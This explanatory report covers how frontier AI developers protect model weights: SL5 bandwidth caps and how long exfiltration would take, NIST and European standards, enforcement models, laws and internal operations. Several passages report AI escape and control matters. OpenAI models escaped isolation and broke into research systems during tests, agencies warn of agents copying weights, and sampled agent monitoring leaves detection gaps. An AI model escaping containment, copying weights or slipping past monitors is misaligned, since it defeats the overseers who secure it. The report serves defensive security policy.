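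Two of the draft's rules work poorly together. Every terminal on the isolated network has to be inside a secure zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a secure zone without an escort. An ordinary researcher at SenL-3 or SenL-4 would therefore need a weight custodian as an escort for the whole working day. The developer could avoid this by promoting most of its researchers to SenL-5, but then the level would no longer be limited to a small group. A later version will probably have to separate permission to enter a secure zone from permission to handle the weights.

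### One control worked through: the cap on outgoing data

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to prevent information from leaking out and to run leak tests at a frequency it chooses. For weight enclaves, the SL5 standard adds that prevention means the hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND already asks for at SL4.

How much protection this gives depends on the speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is

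time = size in bits / bits per second.

At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, this gives 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it gives 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. (A megabit is an eighth of a megabyte.)

The same limit applies to legitimate output. A token of plain text takes about four bytes, or 32 bits. The last column of the table assumes that each AI agent produces 50 tokens a second and that every token leaves the enclave uncompressed.

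| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Agents whose full output fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |

For a few hundred agents, the strictest cap hardly restricts their work. But a developer that has automated its research might run 100,000 agents, which would need 160 megabits per second, and at that speed a full copy of the model could leave in 14 hours. The control is therefore weakest in the situation the standard was designed for. The paper acknowledges that the cap works only while the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and it suggests ways to keep the output small. The developer could strip out the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, or send out only a research plan and have weaker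 models outside the enclave carry it out. If such measures removed 90% of the traffic, the cap could fall to 16 megabits per second and a full copy would take nearly six days to leave.

Even 93 days is short for an attacker who is prepared to spend years. The cap works better with monitoring, which the draft also requires. A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out legitimate traffic, and somebody would probably notice. A thief who used only a tenth of it to stay hidden would need two and a half years, and by then the model would be far behind the frontier. But a thief could also compress the weights before sending them, and halving their size would halve the time.

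To test this control, a tester inside the enclave turns off every software restriction and sends a file of random data as fast as possible for an hour. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, at most 450 megabytes can arrive in that time. If more arrives, the control has failed, regardless of what is documented. The tester should also look for ways around the cap, such as a forgotten maintenance port.

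The control does not specify a speed, however. An appendix lists the figure as an open question, to be settled according to the size of the model and the threat. The control also leaves the frequency of the tests to the developer. Two companies could meet the control as written, one with a cap of 1 megabit per second and the other with a cap of 100 megabits per second.

The cap also does not protect algorithmic know-how, because a 100-kilobyte file of code would get through the strictest cap in the table in less than a second.

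### What the cap costs research and training

The cap would most affect researchers who study how models work internally. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. A full record for one token is 3.2 megabytes and takes 26 seconds to send out at 1 megabit per second. The record for a page of 1,000 tokens would take seven hours. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the enclave, where they could not write code interactively, and bring out only the results.

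Training across several sites is affected even more. In the usual method, each site works on part of the data, and the sites repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per correction, one exchange is 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The draft also forbids direct network links between enclaves, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. A six-hour courier trip carrying 2 terabytes averages about 740 megabits per second, but training normally needs exchanges far more often than a courier can make them. The draft offers one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients on drives once a day.

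Developers are instead spreading training across several sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together almost in real time. According to the paper, companies do this because a single site runs short of power, cooling and space. A developer that followed the SL5 draft would have to find enough of all three at one site or train at a smaller scale.

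The Task Force would relax the rule if someone could show that a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, using several encryption devices in series if necessary. It lists this among its three most important open questions, along with whether private background checks can ever be good enough without government help.

Under the draft, all data from outside waits in a physically separate area while software screens it for poisoned training examples and other hidden attacks, and people review whatever the software flags. Developers must use this kind of detection and help improve it, but according to the draft, even the best available is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. A developer that met every requirement would therefore be much better protected against theft than against sabotage through incoming data.

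### The official texts in late 2026

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, but slowly. In 2025 it aimed to publish the first full draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it instead published *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of a single overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications or sort résumés. In its next announcement, in October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI and the NSA's AI Security Center have new official names for the same reason.

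Four of the five planned overlays are for organisations that use or adapt AI. The fifth is for developers and would link the catalogue's controls to NIST's existing advice on secure development and dangerous misuse. NIST had not released a draft of the developer overlay by late October.

Users are also the main audience for a second NIST project. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers the security of AI components, the use of AI in defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* highlights the examples of a power grid balancing its load and a customer-service department. A frontier developer could use the profile to organise its security programme, but the profile does not explain how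 to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights.

The data-centre draft by Guo and Tomlinson comes closer, naming model theft, data poisoning and distillation among the threats and treating AI agents as possible insiders. It also mentions that a high-security data centre can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. This is the SL5 control in outline, but the draft gives no figure for the limit. The draft covers only the computing environment. A separate effort will cover the site, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, all of which a state attacker might prefer to target instead of attacking the servers directly. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) observes that the draft presents security as a shared duty of operators, customers and model owners but puts more of the detailed obligations on operators. When a developer rents its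 machines, much of the work therefore falls to the company that operates the data centre.

In October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices specifically for organisations that train and test advanced agents, covering cases where a model oversteps its instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their environment, and they single out the copying of model weights as a channel to restrict. The SL5 standard acknowledges this threat but leaves it for a later version. The agencies' definition excludes anything an agent does on an attacker's instructions, so it doesn't cover a spy who tricks a model into sending out its weights. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of a NIST consortium working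 on agents commented on the text.

The NSA had already published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with the FBI, CISA and partner agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run models built by somebody else, but it includes some of the most direct official advice on model weights. It recommends keeping them in a separate, highly restricted enclave or a hardware security module. It does not specify how strong that isolation has to be or which attacker it should stop.

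Britain's government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification the same year and later into a full European standard. The principles include tracking and protecting assets such as models, and limiting how fast outsiders can query a model, which helps a little against distillation. But the same text has to suit both frontier developers and small firms that sell products such as booking assistants for dentists, so it sets minimum requirements for the whole market. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are drafting a separate specification, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

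| Text | State in late 2026 | Main audience | What it offers against theft of frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | One outline | Users of AI; one planned overlay for developers | No published controls for frontier developers |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Organisations that adopt AI | General security aims |
| Data-centre analysis | First public draft | Data-centre operators | Names the threat and some measures, without figures |
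| October practices | Final, voluntary | Developers that train and test agents | Limits on a model copying itself |
| NSA and allied guidance | Final, voluntary | Organisations running others' models | Isolated storage for weights |
| British code and ETSI standard | Final | Everyone who builds or runs AI | General protection of assets |

Non-profit organisations produced the two texts that start from the threat of frontier weights being stolen, RAND's for SL3 and the Task Force's for SL5. Government supplied the catalogue and many of the individual specifications, but those outside government have so far done more to adapt them to frontier AI.

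### Three objections to relying on standards

Critics often complain that technical standards go out of date, and NIST has the same worry about its own guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports NIST's conclusion, from a workshop with more than 400 participants, that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture" when organisations apply them to AI. Automated attacks may move faster than the people responding to them. The pace of change in AISI's tests between April and December also suggests that guidance may go out of date.

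The objection is strong against rules that depend on an attacker being slow, such as a 30-day deadline for installing security updates. It is weaker against physical limits, because even a model that can break into any server cannot push data through a cable faster than the hardware allows. The cap could still become outdated if developers learn to fit the same ability into a model a tenth of the size, since 93 days would then become nine. In that case, the overlay format allows NIST or the Task Force to change the number and keep the requirement.

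Standards can also reward paperwork. In the SL5 draft, ten of the 43 controls mostly direct the developer to NIST's guidance on supply chains, and a company could meet one of them, an inventory of suppliers, with a well-kept spreadsheet. Tests like the dummy export and the random file are the best remedy, because a company cannot pass them by writing a policy. But no test can prove that a chip has no hidden back door, so some dependence on documents is unavoidable for the supply chain. The draft combines tests on a sample of chips with X-rays, supplier reviews and records of origin.

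The most serious objection is that companies help write the rules that will apply to them. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, as did staff of Irregular, which sells security assessments to developers. Mondaq advises companies to comment on NIST's data-centre draft to make sure it leaves them enough flexibility, partly because voluntary NIST texts have become contract terms in the past.

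There is still good reason to involve them, because people who run a system know which measures would break it. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), NIST's overlay for supercomputers, has co-authors from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and other laboratories that operate such machines, and Guo and Tomlinson report that the field received it well. The SL5 draft would cut a developer's best models off from the internet, so it does not read like an attempt to avoid strict requirements. Large companies might even welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

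Company influence is a bigger concern where the draft is silent. The developer chooses its own bandwidth cap and how often to test it. Its security chief also certifies that the secure rooms meet the standard, while a government official does this for rooms that hold state secrets. The draft rightly lists this self-certification among its open questions, because a security chief usually answers to the company's executives, and refusing to certify a room would delay their schedule.

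## How security standards are enforced

No developer has to follow the SL5 draft or RAND's SL3 overlay, and most of the official texts are voluntary too. A standard becomes binding when someone with power over the developer adopts it, checks compliance and penalizes failure to comply. A regulator, a large customer or a group of competitors can do this, and other industries have tried all three.

### RAND's four models

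*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, develops four governance models for securing frontier AI. It draws on a study of American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors, and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security field.

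| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | The White House budget office and the federal purchasing agency | A consortium of developers and other interested parties | Each developer |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and penetration testers | An outside assessor | An outside auditor, then a committee | Nobody has to |
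| What failure costs | Fines, public naming, suspension of operations | Loss of federal customers | Loss of the certificate, in public | Reputation |
| Closest existing regime | Chemical and nuclear plants | FedRAMP, for cloud services | The payment-card standard | None |
| RAND's rating for security | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low | Low |

RAND's second model extends FedRAMP, the program the federal government uses to approve cloud services. The other matches between models and older regimes follow from how RAND groups those regimes by purpose.

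In the fourth model, government would help write standards, share intelligence, and let developers use its penetration testing and staff vetting. Current US federal policy is close to this model. Around the end of September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal risk controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

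RAND's ratings are judgements about the regimes' design. There is little public data on how secure the firms in these regimes are, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime protects best, but they could identify where several regimes went wrong.

### How the older regimes performed

The chemical programme set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each high-risk plant proposed its own way to meet them, and officials reviewed the plans. GAO found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. The legal authority for the programme expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it. The 2015 information-sharing law has also lapsed twice, which suggests that a new AI security law should not expire just because Congress misses a renewal deadline.

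FedRAMP had trouble keeping up with demand, and cloud companies waited so long for authorisation that some agencies used unauthorised services. A version for AI would have the same weakness, and it would affect only developers that want federal customers.

Defence contracts require contractors to protect sensitive military information, and for years the Pentagon let contractors confirm their own compliance. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found some without multifactor authentication, one of the basic measures in RAND's SL1. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

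The payment-card industry wrote its own security standard after widespread fraud. The standard requires specific measures but accepts alternatives that achieve the same result. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to check merchants and found that some tools missed known vulnerabilities, so merchants with serious weaknesses could still receive certificates.

The electricity industry's standards body, NERC, was formed in response to a 1965 blackout that cut power to more than 30 million people. Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. In 2019, GAO still found that the industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised best practice.

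Grid companies and card networks had a strong reason to police one another because one careless member could harm the rest, but frontier developers depend on each other much less. A card network can stop a merchant from taking cards, while a consortium of AI developers could do little more than withdraw a certificate. The Frontier Model Forum, the obvious host for such a scheme, has so far offered guidance that developers are free to ignore, such as its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices.

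Enforcement of the federal health-privacy law is the clearest example of the risks of self-assessment. In the law's early years, the regulator mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread non-compliance. The law covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the regulator had only 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations.

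Frontier AI would be much easier to inspect. If the rules covered ten developers, 60 inspectors would be enough to assign six to each. Finding inspectors who understand both machine learning and state espionage would be harder than paying them, but the regulator would not have to rely on random checks or the companies' own assurances.

### What the law demands now

| Law | Which developers | Duty concerning weights | Does it set a level? | Main penalty |
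|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Adequate protection; the Code lists measures | Partly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a security approach | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
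| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | Suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | Follow a framework that the Pentagon has to write | Not in the act itself | Loss of contracts |

(FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The table counts those used to train a model.)

The European Union comes closest to RAND's first model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code must define a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly the class of attacker at RAND's SL3. It must also cover any other attackers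 the developer expects, so whether the developer has to defend against a state depends largely on its own forecast.

For unreleased weights, the Code calls for a register of all copies, encryption in storage and background checks on people with access, among other measures. A developer can use other measures that achieve the same purpose. If someone steals the weights, the developer must report the theft to the EU AI Office within five days of learning of it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

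California's SB 53 gives developers more discretion. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can therefore punish a developer for failing to follow its framework, but not for choosing weak security measures.

SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied the weights would probably not have hurt anyone yet, so the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would close the gap by making any unauthorised copying of the weights reportable within 15 days.

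New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than the 15 days California allows. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both laws and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, as transparency measures that Anthropic supported while the risks seemed too unclear for more precise regulation.

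The US defence authorisation act follows RAND's second model. Section 1513 (section 1627 in the Senate's draft) requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework must address insiders, tampering and theft, and build on existing NIST publications and contractor rules. This could become the strictest American requirement because the Pentagon can refuse to buy from developers that don't meet the level it sets, although it accepted contractors' own assurances for years.

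### What companies write to satisfy these laws

A developer can meet several of these laws with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI says is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", serves as the company's framework under Californian law and also addresses the EU Code. The non-profit evaluator METR has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code and leaves placeholders for a developer to fill in. Templates make compliance cheaper for small companies, but they also show that a finished document proves little about how secure the weights are.

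A law that punishes companies for breaking their security promises can also discourage them from making ambitious ones. Investigators could test a promise to withstand criminal gangs more easily than a promise of "industry-leading protection", whose meaning lawyers could dispute for years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He worries that any developer could game a required report if it chose to.

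Disclosure is still useful. Employees can compare what a company publishes with what they see at work, courts can enforce the published text, and customers or journalists can notice when the company lowers its own standard. But a company can comply fully with SB 53 and remain unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

By autumn, two leading developers were asking Congress for more than disclosure requirements. In September, OpenAI called for national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, with evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

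OpenAI's next proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, came out on 21 October and dealt directly with security. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, companies that host and run models, companies that offer them to the public, and users. Part of the background was a security failure at OpenAI. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models had escaped their isolation and broken into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

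Making each party responsible for securing what it controls is sensible, because a developer's weights often sit in another company's data centre and neither company can secure the whole system. SB 53, by contrast, puts its duties on the developer alone. The word "secure" is still no more precise than the EU's "adequate" until someone specifies which attackers a system has to withstand. A rule that covers users also has to distinguish between a bank running thousands of agents and a person with a chatbot.

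On 30 November, the chief executive of Anthropic published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The last is the most important for security. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

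Amodei's November plan goes further than Anthropic's June framework because it would make security a condition of continuing to build, which would give a developer a much stronger reason to pay for it. The June framework would require a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and regular penetration tests, with the categories of findings reported to a government agency. It also describes a power to block models on four grounds, which cover missing reports, poor evaluations and dangerous models but not weak protection of the weights.

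Amodei also wants the United States to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, act against distillation, and tighten export controls on China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He welcomed the White House accord but argued that the public could be endangered if a single company backed away from its voluntary commitments.

Congress already has several bills before it. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would turn California and New York's approach into federal law and permanently override the states. In a preliminary assessment, Mowshowitz (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*) noted that enforcement would depend on one under secretary at the Commerce Department, and that nobody else could act if that official chose not to. The Great American AI Act would add independent audits and security testing,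 according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

A narrow rule on the theft of model weights may have a better chance of passing than a general AI law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, but a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks some measures could attract 70 or more senators, and suggests requiring companies to fix the risk of weight theft before they train more powerful models. Congress could also attach such a rule to a must-pass bill, as it did with the Pentagon's AI framework.

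### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when the companies that a regulator oversees come to control its decisions or rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture within hours. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let established developers write the terms and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off.

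The first complaint has less force when the rules apply only to the largest companies. Anthropic's June proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below those thresholds would have no duties under it. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the cost. The cost could reach them through customers, for example if a bank that has seen a large developer's security audit asks a small developer for one too.

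Amodei also argues that complying with the new rules should not shield a developer from liability for harm, and that states should remain free to set stricter ones. He is opposing the protection an established company would most want from a friendly regulator, so his plan is hard to explain as a simple attempt to avoid liability. It could still serve Anthropic's interests, since the company already does much of what the plan would require.

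Le Pogam's second complaint deserves a more detailed answer than the November plan's call for clear procedures, and Anthropic's June framework offers one. It suggests that the agency could act only on listed violations and would have to go to court for a remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would suit security rules because a judge can more easily examine whether a company failed a specified test than whether its model is too dangerous.

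Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing for other reasons. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a single licensing body could not understand every risk of a general-purpose technology and would face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He also doubts that a wholly hands-off approach will work, and proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims.

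Private auditors can draw on better-paid experts than government can usually hire, but the payment-card scanners show that private checks may fail when nobody oversees them. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. For the similar problem with safety evaluators, Anthropic proposes that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with money from a common fund. The same arrangement would suit security auditors, and would combine the private expertise Ball favors with a modest role for government.

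### Would a mandate raise security?

The case for a mandate starts with the argument that developers would rationally spend less on security than is best for society. Their current defences are consistent with this. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated state attackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

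A developer that voluntarily improves its security can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve protection of the weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, has released four models since mid-October. A rule requiring the same protection from every developer would remove most of this disadvantage, at least against American rivals. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend that officials plan mandatory testing and information sharing now, in case voluntary arrangements fail.

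A penalty has to be large enough to change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, raising security spending to the level best for society left the developer about $468 million worse off. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would hardly affect that decision. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would match the $468 million for a company with $15.6 billion in annual revenue, if the fine were certain. If the chance of a fine were one in two, the company would need $31.2 billion in revenue for the expected fine to match that amount. Suspension is a stronger threat, because a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, and a six-day shutdown would cost it more than $468 million in revenue.

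Even a strong penalty cannot make developers adopt protections that do not exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* estimated that developers need two to three years to reach SL4, so if a law demanded it within six months, they would have to stop work, seek an exemption or pretend to comply. A realistic law could require SL3 soon and set dates for the long preparations, such as ordering hardware and designing buildings. Legal duties also have to be enforced. Auditors found basic protections missing at health providers and defence contractors that were already legally required to have them.

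The decade-old chemical guidance gives good reason to fear that a mandate would freeze security practice. The risk is greatest when lawmakers put technical details into a statute. They could instead specify which attackers a developer must withstand, leave the measures to a standards body that revises them every year, and require regular tests by outsiders. A developer could substitute a better measure if it passed the tests. This approach requires a capable security team, which many small health providers lacked but a frontier developer should have.

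The burden on smaller firms is harder to avoid, because much of the cost of security does not shrink with the company. A programme costing $50 million a year would take 10% of a developer's revenue if it earned $500 million, but less than 0.2% if it earned $30 billion. Exempting small companies solves this only if their models would be less dangerous if stolen. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a frontier model and still be exempt from California's framework duty, which depends on revenue. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory.

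Model capability is a better threshold for security rules than company size, because a thief gains as much from a small developer's frontier model as from a large developer's. A small developer at the frontier should therefore meet the same standard, but there is a good case for giving it more public help, such as shared secure facilities or subsidised testing. Much lighter rules are enough for companies well behind the frontier, particularly if anyone can already download a model as capable as theirs.

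## What developers must do themselves

A legal duty to protect model weights works only if the developer's staff do things like close accounts, isolate machines and investigate strange log entries. Private operation is the daily running of models, computers, staff access and incident response, and it has eight main functions. The speeds in the table are rough guides for a company that expects skilled attackers, not requirements from a standard.

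| Function | What it needs | Who acts | How fast | What stops an outside agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who can touch the weights | A list of people and programs with access, and the reason for each | Security staff and research managers | Minutes to remove access | It doesn't know who needs what for today's work |
| Keeping copies few | A register of every copy, including modified versions | Research and infrastructure teams | The same day | It can't see a copy that an engineer made this morning |
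| Securing training and serving clusters | A map of which machines have to communicate | Infrastructure engineers and the cloud provider | Continuously, with weeks for a redesign | It has no administrator access, and a mistake could stop the service |
| Checking suppliers | An inventory of components and contractors, and what each can reach | Purchasing, security and engineering staff | Before first use and after every update | It can vet a supplier but not see how the developer connected it |
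| Monitoring staff and AI agents | Logs, and knowledge of normal behaviour | Security analysts and automated monitors | Seconds for agents, hours for people | It has no record of what is normal at the company |
| Screening customers | Identity, payment and usage records | Teams that investigate misuse | Seconds to block, days to investigate | It usually needs legal process to read the records |
| Patching | A list of software versions, and news of flaws | Engineers at the developer and its suppliers | Hours for exposed systems | It can announce a flaw but not install the fix |
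| Responding to incidents | Logs, and authority to shut systems down | An incident team and executives | Minutes to hours | It arrives after the first decisions |

Government can supply some of the information developers need, such as news of a software flaw or a compromised supplier. Giving officials permanent access to developers' systems to do the rest of the security work would create more access keys that could leak. In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers.

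### Access and copies

Many employees who work with the weights need them only occasionally. Suppose 200 employees have standing access, meaning permission that is always on. Over a 730-hour month, a thief with their passwords has 146,000 account-hours in which to reach the weights. If each employee has to request access each time and uses the weights for four hours a month, the total falls to 800, a cut of more than 99%. The thief can still file a request, but a colleague has to approve it and may know that the supposed applicant is on holiday, which a government official would not.

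In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, but it doesn't give the numbers. Its August risk report lists ten controls on the weights. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these include approval by two people, hardware security keys, machines that run only approved programs, and a rule that privileged cloud users log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have exceptions.

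Counting copies is hard because developers keep many modified versions of each model. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes versions without safeguards for testing, versions that researchers have trained to misbehave to study the behaviour, and versions with looser limits for approved cyber defenders. Each is usually as large as the original and is another copy that a thief could steal. The versions without safeguards would be the most useful to a thief.

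The essay recommends that developers list every version of their models and automatically sort the list to find those that need a full risk assessment. It credits Anthropic with publishing an inventory in February 2026, though Anthropic appears to have grouped every variant of a model under one name. The inventory shows the public which models the company uses, but a security team needs to know where every copy is and who holds it.

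### Training and serving clusters

A training cluster can run with far fewer outside connections than a cluster that serves customers. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Engineers then have to list the exceptions, so they need to know every legitimate connection. Blocking one by mistake can halt a training run, and a thief can use an exception that engineers forget to remove to send stolen data out.

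Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic enforced the limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 requires it to be enforced in hardware. An attacker who takes control of network equipment may be able to raise its limit remotely, whereas raising a hardware limit would require someone to enter the building.

Developers need a separate defence against tampering. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The check should fail if an attacker has secretly swapped the model for an altered one. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that its models send internally, which has already exposed one harmless fault. The check would not detect poisoning that happened before Anthropic recorded the model's weights as genuine.

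### Suppliers of code, hardware and labour

A developer's software includes open-source packages that volunteers maintain and its competitors also use. AI Frontiers notes that each company would like the others to pay for fixing these packages. A developer can still choose which version to install, test it in isolation and delay unexpected updates. The developer depends more on the supplier's records for hardware.

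People who rate a model's answers are also suppliers, and two of Anthropic's failures in 2026 involved them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, took part in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody noticed for 11 months. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

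In the second case, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which gave them access to the powerful Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. An outside tip exposed them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never reached the weights. A government warning could have alerted Anthropic as the tip did, but only Anthropic could cancel the key.

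### Staff and AI agents

A company has to know what behaviour is ordinary to recognise what is suspicious. An engineer who reads 40 internal documents at midnight may be stealing them or preparing for a launch. The engineer's manager can often settle the question with one phone call.

AI agents are harder to monitor because of their numbers. Anthropic used automated monitors to review the records of its internal agents afterwards, but for much of the traffic it reviewed only a sample. If the monitor samples a share s of actions independently, the chance that it sees at least one of n harmful actions is

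1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

The sampling rates below come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and the other columns apply the formula.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Chance of seeing one of 10 actions | One of 100 | One of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Other traffic in which models use tools | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
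| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A monitor that sampled 0.2% of whole sessions would do worse on long ones, because its chance of seeing a given session would stay at 0.2% however long the session lasted. The monitor also has to recognise a harmful action when it sees one. About 50 cases a week reached human reviewers.

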